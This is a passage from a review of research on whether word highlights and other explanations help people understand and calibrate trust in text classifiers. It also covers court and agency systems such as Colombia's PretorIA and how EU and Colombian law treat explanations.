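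| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Before they saw explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. None of the explanation methods significantly improved their predictions on the reviews. However, the margins of error are wide enough that a gain of ten points is still possible, so the study does not show that the explanations were useless. The only significant result was for LIME on income records (p = 0.014), and it is weaker evidence than that p-value suggests. If no method worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value this low about 13% of the time.

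Text may be harder because the words differ from one review to the next. Every income record has the same columns, so a student who learns that education matters can use this on the next record, but learning that "bittersweet" mattered in one review doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. Complaints may fall in between, because words such as "premium" and headings such as "Form T-4" recur in thousands of files.

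Hase and Bansal describe one review sentence on which explanations failed: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The classifier labeled it positive. LIME listed five words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the small model's starting value was 0.91. According to LIME's output, the classifier would have labeled almost anything positive. The edited version changed three of the five words, and the classifier labeled it negative. After seeing explanations, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. A screen that highlighted these five words without the numbers would have hidden that LIME's explanation gave almost no reason for the label.

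Alqaraawi and colleagues found that coloured maps of the important areas in pictures made people slightly better at predicting a neural network's answers. Sixty-four people predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures, after seeing 12 similar pictures with the network's answers. Those who also saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14. The maps helped people name details that the network responded to, but this knowledge did not help them much with new pictures.

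### Language models in place of people

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use a model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model with the same architecture as the classifier, once with explanations in its input and once without. The score is the difference in how often each version predicts the classifier's answer:

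$$\text{Sim} = \text{ACC}(\text{with explanations}) - \text{ACC}(\text{without explanations})$$

The justification is earlier work that found a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of how useful an explanation is.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can ignore the explanation. If a model does, its score will be the same with and without the explanation, and the test will find no benefit even if a caseworker would have learned something. The test could also find a benefit that people would not get, since a model may pick up patterns in an explanation that no person would notice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also relied on language models to make the predictions, so it is still unclear whether a clerk would gain as much from the same explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also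 reports a 2025 result that extends such tests to models that write text, where explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

### Misreading the marks

People may fail to learn from a highlight because they don't read it as its designer intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences in which each word had a red background of random strength. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people read the colours as intended, only the strength of the red should affect the rating.

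Colour strength had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell for longer words. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. People rated words higher if the words were strongly positive or negative in themselves, and their ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. The effect of word length appeared again among 25 German speakers who saw sentences from a supposed fact-checking system, and among 60 people who saw real scores from integrated gradients.

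Longer words probably look more important because they have a larger coloured area. In case files, some of the most important words are short. If a classifier relied on "not" in "Her surgery was not denied", a caseworker might think "not" mattered less than "surgery", even if both words were the same colour.

The effect of strongly positive and negative words suggests that people partly rated how important the word seemed to them, rather than what they were asked to rate. One participant could not see why a full stop marked in red would matter, and gave it a 3. A caseworker could discount a heavily marked "Form T-4" for the same reason, and so miss the classifier's fault.

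Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to correct these distortions. Placing bars of equal width above the words removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors stopped the ratings from rising over time, but it replaced the original length effect with a different one. Neither method removed most of the other distortions.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colour of a neighbouring word also affects how important a word seems. They repeated the rating task with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, and again found the effect of word length. With random colours, a strongly marked "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly marked neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important because of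 the contrast. With real SHAP scores the pattern was different, and the word to the right influenced how people read a word in the same phrase.

Jacovi and colleagues say their study shows only that such effects exist, because it covered one language, one kind of display and people without special training. Both studies also dealt with single words, and neither tested whether misreading a colour leads to a worse decision. Still, they give designers a reason to mark whole phrases or sentences instead of shading each word separately, and a caseworker probably doesn't need to know whether "prior" or "authorisation" scored higher.

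### Thinking that one understands

People who misread a display may not realize it. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied this by showing SHAP explanations of single predictions to 40 people without technical training in supervised sessions and to 107 online workers who worked on their own. Participants were less confident in their understanding after the researchers examined it. They had apparently assumed that explanations of a few cases showed them how the system worked in general.

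Hase and Bansal's results are also evidence against relying on people's impressions. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating (4.78), although it had improved students' predictions by only one percentage point. Ratings did not reliably predict whether a student would get the next answer right. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

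This is a problem for any office that judges a display by surveying its staff. The office could first ask staff to predict the labels on ten new files, so that they at least test their understanding before rating the display.

### What raises trust

People usually report more trust when they see an explanation. In an experiment by Norkute and colleagues, reviewers of legal summaries reported more trust with highlights based on the network's attention. It is harder to tell what people are responding to, because displays with little or no information can also increase trust. In a study by Lai and Tan, described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people looked for fake reviews with a classifier's help, and highlighted words increased their trust in its predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

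Eiband and colleagues found a similar result in 2019 with explanations that contained no information. Thirty people used a prototype food recommender and saw a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, so Lai and Tan's result deserves more weight. Together, the two studies suggest that the presence of an explanation can matter as much as its content.

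Two recent experiments found large increases in trust when AI explained its output. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers (34, judging by the reported statistics) worked with AI reviews of program code. Their average trust was 3.41 out of 5 without explanations and 3.99 with full ones. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants decided on loan applications with the help of AI. Their average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with ones adapted to the context, and 4.22 with interactive ones.

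These increases amount to roughly 0.8 standard deviations for the full explanations of code reviews and 1.8 for the interactive explanations of loans. The average effect across the literature is much smaller. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of systems other than generative AI. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If the correlation came from comparing two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

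The average also hides a lot of variation. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the differences between results to something other than chance. Based on their estimate of this spread, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. An office that adds highlights might therefore see a clear rise in trust or none.

Atf and Lewis give slightly different figures for the same result in different places in their meta-analysis. They also call the relationship both "moderate" and "weak", though 0.196 is weak on the scale they use. More importantly, a correlation may only mean that people who like a system rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. Atf and Lewis do not separate surveys that collect such ratings from experiments that added or removed an explanation.

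### Trust among the public

In Dutch survey experiments published in 2023, Grimmelikhuijsen described two invented government decisions to members of the public: a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for an algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, but the effects differed between the two cases. Publishing an agency's code may therefore not reassure claimants, and an explanation may work better in some kinds of case than in others.

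Trust can also depend on who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a study in which Vienna residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, not a company, had made it. If a claimant trusts a system because of the court's reputation, highlights may add little to that trust, and a high trust rating will not show that she understood the highlights.

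### Whether trust follows reliability

Suppose caseworkers rate their trust in two classifiers from 1 to 5. One classifier is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The office tests plain text and two kinds of highlights, with these invented results.

| Display | Trust in the 95% classifier | Trust in the 70% classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Highlights A | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
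| Highlights B | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Highlights A raise average trust by 0.6 points, about the same as the increase in the code-review study. But the gap in trust between the two classifiers stays at 0.2 points, so the caseworkers are no better at telling which one deserves their trust. Highlights B lower average trust, which would look like a failure in a survey, but they widen the gap to 1.4 points. A study that tests only one classifier or reports only average trust cannot distinguish these outcomes.

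Most of the trust results above do not show that people's trust followed the system's reliability. Lai and Tan's random highlights contained no information about when the classifier was right, so any trust they created could not have followed its reliability. The code-review study compared scores across explanation formats, but not between good and bad reviews. In Grimmelikhuijsen's invented cases, members of the public had no record of right and wrong decisions. Atf and Lewis do not break down their 90 studies by how reliable each system was.

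In the loan experiment, participants made 15 decisions with each of two AI systems, one of them called "Good AI". Experts' trust was well calibrated across the two systems. Explanations influenced novices most, and people with interactive explanations were especially confident that the Good AI was reliable. These results provide some evidence that explanations can help knowledgeable people trust the right system, but the study is preliminary by its own description, and experts might have told the two systems apart without any explanation.

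Ribeiro and colleagues tested understanding and trust in the same people. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow instead of wolves. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. They saw the pictures first unmarked, then with the parts that were important to each prediction marked.

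| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

Trust fell in this experiment because the students had found a real fault in the classifier, and a good display should have that effect. However, they had no sound classifier to compare it with, so the experiment does not show whether the same display would also have lowered their trust in a sound one. Being asked the same questions twice may also have made some of them suspicious.

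An accurate system can lose trust too. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe experiments by Springer and Whittaker with a program that judged the mood of people's written accounts of their experiences and highlighted the words it had used. The program was accurate, but users were disappointed to find that it only added up weights for single words and ignored the context. Their opinion of it fell further than its results justified. A clerk who sees that a reliable complaints classifier only adds up weights for "surgery" and "denied" could react the same way and start to overturn correct labels.

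If a classifier is right 95% of the time and caseworkers needlessly redo its work, even an empty explanation might save time by persuading them to stop. But the explanation would be just as persuasive if the classifier got worse, for instance after the call centre introduced a new form. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives them what they need to decide for themselves. An accuracy figure from recent files, broken down by label, would give reluctant caseworkers a sound reason to rely on the classifier, and the figure would fall if the classifier got worse.

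An office can test at little expense whether its own display helps caseworkers recognize a poor classifier. It would need two versions of its classifier, one deliberately trained on poor data, and a set of old files whose correct labels the caseworkers do not see. Half the caseworkers would see the labels from both versions beside plain text, and the other half would see the same labels with highlights. If the highlights are informative, the caseworkers who see them should more often identify the worse version and give the right reason.

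## Systems in use, and what the law asks of them

### From Prometea to PretorIA

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right by filing a *tutela*, a petition that the judge must decide within ten days. Every decided file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which may review it. Saavedra and Upegui report that the court received about 12,000 of these files a week in 2019 and issued 404 rulings on such cases that year. Although one ruling can cover several files, the court reviews only a tiny share of what it receives.

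Two justices, drawn by lot each month, decide which files the court will review. They choose at their discretion, nobody can appeal their choice, and they consider only some of the files. Law students at the court write summaries for a unit that preselects cases and has one member from each justice's office. A petitioner can also ask the justices to consider a file. After allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence the selection, the court adopted a list of criteria in 2015, such as a novel subject or the urgent need to protect a right. The order announcing the chosen cases must briefly name the criteria used.

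The Colombian court first turned to a predictive system, Prometea, which it tried between November 2018 and January 2019. City prosecutors in Buenos Aires use Prometea to find out how similar cases ended, propose the same solution and draft an opinion. According to its developers at the University of Buenos Aires, Prometea went through 2,016 decisions in under two minutes and suggested 32 priority cases, which would have taken a person 96 working days. These figures measure speed, but they don't show whether the justices would have chosen the same 32 cases or how many of the other 1,984 were urgent.

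The same developers then built PretorIA for the court. It checks the text of lower-court rulings for categories that court staff defined, starting with the right to health. It does not predict outcomes or suggest cases. In the second half of 2020, four specialists at the court took over the code and learned to write the classification rules. The court can therefore read and change every rule without the developers' help.

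For each ruling, PretorIA shows a summary sheet listing which categories the rules found and which they did not. Staff can also search for rulings by category or word, and see statistics on how often each category occurs. A law student looking for health cases about children, for example, could find them without opening every file.

### What the court had measured by 2021

The court's team told Saavedra and Upegui that people label a set of 2,500 rulings by hand for comparison with PretorIA's labels. The comparison can show that a rule needs changing or that a category should be removed. The team expected to label new groups of rulings periodically for as long as it used hand-written rules, partly because the categories change with the court's needs.

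A set of 2,500 rulings is large enough for common categories but not for rare ones. If a category occurs in 1% of rulings, a random sample of that size contains about 25 examples. Suppose the rules find 20 of them. By the usual statistical standards, the court could conclude only that its rules find between 61% and 91% of such cases. To check a rare category properly, the team would have to find more examples without using PretorIA, which would return only those its rules already recognise.

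PretorIA was not yet in regular use when Saavedra and Upegui published their report in March 2021. They give no accuracy figure for it and no measurement of the time it saves, but they think it is likely to save time because a computer labels text faster than a person does. The students still have to decide whether to trust the summary sheet or read the ruling anyway, and extra information can slow people down, as highlights did in the experiment on praise messages. Saavedra and Upegui suggest timing the students' summaries with and without PretorIA, or counting how many files the justices get through in a month. Their fact sheet, which describes PretorIA at the testing stage, records no audit, no assessment of its effect on human rights and no public participation in decisions about it.

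### PretorIA in 2026

PretorIA now processes about 4,500 cases a day, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system. People still review each case individually and select cases by hand. *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (Sarasua, 2026) cites a newspaper interview with the court's new president, Paola Meneses, with a headline that gives the number of petitions arriving as 5,000 a day. If these are working days, petitions are arriving at roughly double the 2019 rate. *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (Semana, 2026) reports that most of the petitions concern health and that the court would not clear its backlog until 2028. The court might be even further behind without PretorIA, so the backlog doesn't show that the system has failed.

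No published evaluation seems to have filled the gaps that Saavedra and Upegui left in 2021. The Blavatnik School quotes a Colombian lawyer who in July 2025 called PretorIA "valuable in improving case detection and efficiency". The quote is useful as a practitioner's opinion, but it does not measure how many relevant cases PretorIA finds or how much time it saves.

The Blavatnik School writes that Prometea cuts the selection of urgent cases at the Constitutional Court from 96 days to two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui trace these numbers to the abandoned trial of late 2018, and found that the developers' website later attributed them to PretorIA. The Blavatnik School also reports that Prometea identifies relevant cases with 96% accuracy. To interpret that figure, readers would need to know who decided which cases were relevant and how many relevant cases Prometea missed.

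The Blavatnik School calls PretorIA a "trained search engine", which leaves some doubt about how it works today. If staff have only refined the rules, its labels still come from conditions people wrote. If the court has added a statistical model, staff can no longer find the reason for every label by reading a rule.

### What an exact list leaves out

When a system uses hand-written rules, its interface can show the matches that produced the label. The display is then guaranteed to reflect how the system chose the label, provided it also shows any expression that the rules required to be absent.

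Even a complete display of this kind cannot show why the court has these categories and not others. Sierra Cadena (2024), a law professor at the Universidad del Rosario, describes the construction of 33 selection criteria. Each rule exists because someone decided that a circumstance was worth looking for. A ruling may raise an important question that nobody has thought to write a rule for. This is most likely with novel subjects, which the court particularly wants to find.

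The display also doesn't show when a rule has missed a case. When the summary sheet marks a category as absent, either the ruling does not concern that subject or the rule has failed to detect it. If a rule for "child's access to treatment" looks for "minor" and "medicine", it will miss a ruling that reads only "the girl cannot obtain her insulin". In 2020 some rulings still reached the court on paper, so software had to turn scanned pages into text, and one misread letter can make a rule fail. Suppose a category applies to 2% of the 4,500 cases in a day and the rules find 90% of these. They would find 81 cases and miss nine, and nothing on the screen would distinguish those nine from the thousands of cases to which the category does not apply.

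PretorIA classifies the ruling, so it also depends on what the lower-court judge chose to write. If a judge rejected a petition without mentioning that the petitioner was pregnant, no rule can find the pregnancy. A full and accurate list of matches could therefore fail to show the omission that makes the case worth reviewing.

Finally, the label does not explain why the justices selected a case. If 300 rulings have the same label and the justices choose two, the matched words may be almost identical for all 300. The justices' discussions are confidential, and the court's rules do not require them to give reasons for each case.

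Saavedra and Upegui saw no tangible risk to individual rights, since nobody has a right to have a case selected and PretorIA only organises information already in the file. This seems a little too reassuring, because students who start by searching for categories may spend less time on files that have none, much as participants in the toxicity experiment overlooked comments without highlights. Some safeguards do not depend on the labels. Petitioners can ask for consideration, and officials such as the ombudsman have 15 days to ask the justices to look again at a case they left out. Saavedra and Upegui do recommend monitoring, because a Constitutional Court ruling can also protect people in the same situation who never filed a petition.

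### Highlights for Brazil's Supreme Court

*LegalAnalytics* describes a classifier for appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court. The court screens these appeals using established legal questions called Topics of General Repercussion. The classifier proposes the most relevant topics for each appeal. LIME highlights the appeal's key passages, and the interface compares those passages with relevant precedents.

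LIME only estimates which words mattered, so it cannot guarantee the transparent justification that the system's developers claim for every classification. The comparison with precedents may be more useful to a court official, because she can read the precedent and judge whether the appeal raises the same question, even if the classifier matched the two for a bad reason.

*LegalAnalytics* supports its claim of effectiveness with tests in which dozens of legal experts gave consistently positive feedback. Lawyers would therefore probably be willing to use the interface, but the feedback does not establish that they assign appeals to the right topics more often or notice when the classifier is wrong. Students in Hase and Bansal's study also rated LIME highly on film reviews but learned little from it. To measure an effect on decisions, the court would need to compare officials' decisions with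 and without the highlights, using a set of appeals that includes some the classifier has assigned to the wrong topic.

### A written explanation for Spanish judgments

*Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts judgments into legal categories, such as family law or inheritance law, and explains the label in a sentence. The study used 96,163 judgments from E4Legal Analytics, a Spanish company whose experts had already labelled them for filing.

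Their main classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree checks how often certain words or fragments of words occur. At one point, for example, a tree may send a judgment one way if "hipotec" occurs more often than a threshold, and the other way if it does not. The explanation is assembled in several steps:

1. A program follows the paths through the trees that lead to the label, and keeps the terms that had to occur more often than the threshold.
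2. It replaces fragments with longer terms from the same list that contain them, so that "hipotec" becomes "hipotecario" (mortgage-related).
3. It sorts the terms by frequency and fills in a template, which says that "relevant terms" can explain the classification and then lists "other terms taken into account".

The first step starts from the classifier's actual structure, which is an advantage over asking a language model for a reason afterwards. But it leaves out every test that a judgment passed because a term was rare or absent, so the reader sees only part of each path. The second step makes the explanation easier to read but less exact. The fragment "ecario" becomes "hipotecario", although it also occurs in "bibliotecario" (librarian). Some forests contain 2,000 trees, so the finished sentence also combines many paths into one list.

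A lawyer from E4Legal Analytics helped decide which terms appear first by picking those that seemed relevant from up to 50 frequent terms for each category. The template lists the terms she approved as "relevant" and puts any others under "other terms". The order therefore reflects plausibility to a lawyer more than influence on the label. For instance, she rejected "españa" as a sign of social security law, so the explanation would mention it after the approved terms even if it strongly influenced the label.

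González-González and colleagues report accuracy "well above 90%" in most experiments, but this depends on which labels count as correct. About 40% of the judgments had one or two alternative labels besides the main one. On test data with realistic proportions, the random forest chose the main label for 79.3% to 97.3% of judgments, depending on the area of law. When the alternatives also counted as correct, the range was 88.8% to 98.9%. The higher figures are fair for an archive where a judgment can reasonably go into either of two categories, but the lower ones are more relevant to an office that sends each file to a single team.

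The lawyer considered between 74% and 100% of the terms relevant to their categories. These figures reflect one expert's opinion of the terms, and she worked for the company that supplied the data. González-González and colleagues also judge the explanations understandable for people without legal training, but they did not ask such people to use them. They also did not test whether reading the explanations helped anyone classify judgments better or catch more wrong labels.

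### Grouping mass claims in Stuttgart

IBM built an assistant called OLGA for the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, which faced thousands of similar appeals from car owners over manipulated diesel emissions. OLGA extracts details such as the vehicle model and engine type, and groups the appeals so that judges can deal with similar ones together.

An extracted engine type is either right or wrong, and a judge can check it against the pleading in a few seconds. A link to the source passage is therefore more useful here than a highlight behind a vague label such as "urgent". IBM says that OLGA has cut processing time by more than half. This vendor figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the links to the text contributed. It also doesn't show how often judges notice an appeal in the wrong group, which could matter if they reuse passages from one ruling in the next.

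### The right to information under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. It clearly applies when an insurer's software rejects a claim without human involvement, but probably not when the software only sends a complaint to the billing team.

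This right can apply even when a caseworker makes the final decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an office whose staff accept almost every "not eligible" label. How often caseworkers overrule the classifier would then be legal evidence as well as a measure of reliance.

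In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what the information must contain, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. But it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

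The words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness from explanation interfaces. In the Form T-4 example, the highlights on "ended my cover" would give the complainant an intelligible reason, but not one the classifier applied. LIME highlights are harder to assess because they approximate what the classifier did, and the ruling sets no standard for how accurate an approximation has to be.

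The court's suggestion about different data supports using counterfactual explanations, which an office can produce by reading its rules or by editing the text and rerunning the classifier. However, saying that a complainant should have used a different word tells her little. She needs to know which fact would have changed the result, such as a later date on the insurer's letter.

### The AI Act

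Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

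The law is less clear than it should be about when people can use this right, but they will probably have to wait until 2 December 2027. Most rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first of these dates applies to the uses covered by Article 86, such as certain systems in courts and welfare offices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its own starting date appears to have remained 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

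Many sorting systems may never come under Article 86. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. But the Act exempts a system on this list if it only performs "a narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk. One example in the recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, is a system that classifies incoming documents into categories. A provider who relies on this exemption must document why it applies.

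The exemption fits a classifier that sorts mail into "billing" and "termination". It fits less well when a category anticipates the decision. Suppose a benefits office labels applications "probably ineligible" and gives those files five minutes instead of thirty. The software still sorts documents, but it also affects who receives a full assessment. An office therefore has to look at what happens after sorting before it can decide whether the task is narrow. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or economic situation.

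A system like PretorIA might fall outside the Act for a more basic reason, because the recitals say that the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. If a European court sorted petitions with hand-written keyword rules, the AI Act would probably not apply, even if the rules determined which petitions anyone read. The GDPR does not depend on that distinction, since a decision can be automated whether people wrote the rules or a program learned them.

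### Colombia's rules for judges

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on judges' use of AI. A mother had asked for her autistic son to be exempt from certain healthcare charges and for help with transport. The judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied its answers into his ruling.

The court found that the judge's use of ChatGPT did not violate the right to due process, mainly because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it. However, the court also found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. The court set out twelve principles for the judiciary, including transparency, human control and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It also ordered the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, to publish guidance within four months.

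The main reason for accepting the judge's use of ChatGPT does not apply to PretorIA. Court staff see PretorIA's labels before they choose cases, so the labels can influence the choice. However, PretorIA writes no part of a ruling, and the justices still select the cases. Herrera, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, reads the ruling as allowing AI to support administrative and auxiliary tasks under strict supervision by legal professionals. Labelling rulings for preselection seems to qualify, as long as staff do not treat a missing label as a reason to skip the file.

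The Superior Council published its guidelines in December 2024. According to the Blavatnik School, they bind the whole judicial branch and cover AI systems generally, although the ruling was about generative AI. Courts may use only tools that provide evidence, reasons or justifications for their results, "which must also be understandable to internal and external users". Judicial staff must disclose and document their use of AI. The guidelines contain no separate penalties for violations.

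### When only staff can see the keywords

Suppose an office shows its caseworkers the keywords behind each label but never shows them to the people whose cases it sorts.

| Requirement | Does it cover ordinary sorting by topic? | Would the staff-only list satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to information | Usually not, unless the label largely determines a significant decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Usually not, because of the exemption for narrow tasks | No |
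| AI Act, duties on staff oversight of high-risk systems | Usually not, for the same reason | It could help |
| Colombian judicial guidelines | Yes, if a court uses an AI tool | Only in part |

The first two requirements give rights to the person affected, so an explanation must reach her to satisfy them. Sending her the keyword list would not be enough, because Article 86 would also require the office to explain what part the label played in the decision. She could not tell from a list reading "surgery, denied" whether the label only sent her claim to a certain team or led someone to reject it.

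The staff-only list fits best with the AI Act's duties on human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A keyword list may help staff interpret the output but make them less alert to over-reliance. In several of the experiments described earlier, displays that explained an answer made people more willing to accept it when it was wrong. A provider would therefore need to test whether staff who see the list can detect and overrule wrong labels.

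In Colombia, the phrase "internal and external users" suggests that a court must also consider people outside the court. The list might be enough for a clerk who knows the categories. A petitioner would need at least the category's name in plain language, the rule that produced it, and a statement of whether it affected the selection. With hand-written rules, the court could supply the first two fairly easily. The third is harder because the justices' discussions are confidential.

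Petitioners may also be able to ask for the rules themselves. In 2020, the Constitutional Court told Saavedra and Upegui's organisation, Dejusticia, that it would publish PretorIA's source code and manuals once the system was ready. The Blavatnik School reports that in February 2025, in decision T-067, the same court held that the source code of the government's Covid app was public information and that copyright was not a valid reason to withhold it. An authority that refuses a request for source code must show a real, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest. A similar request for PretorIA's rules would test whether the confidentiality of the selection also covers the software. A patients' organisation that obtained the rules could run them on health rulings it already knows and count how many they miss.
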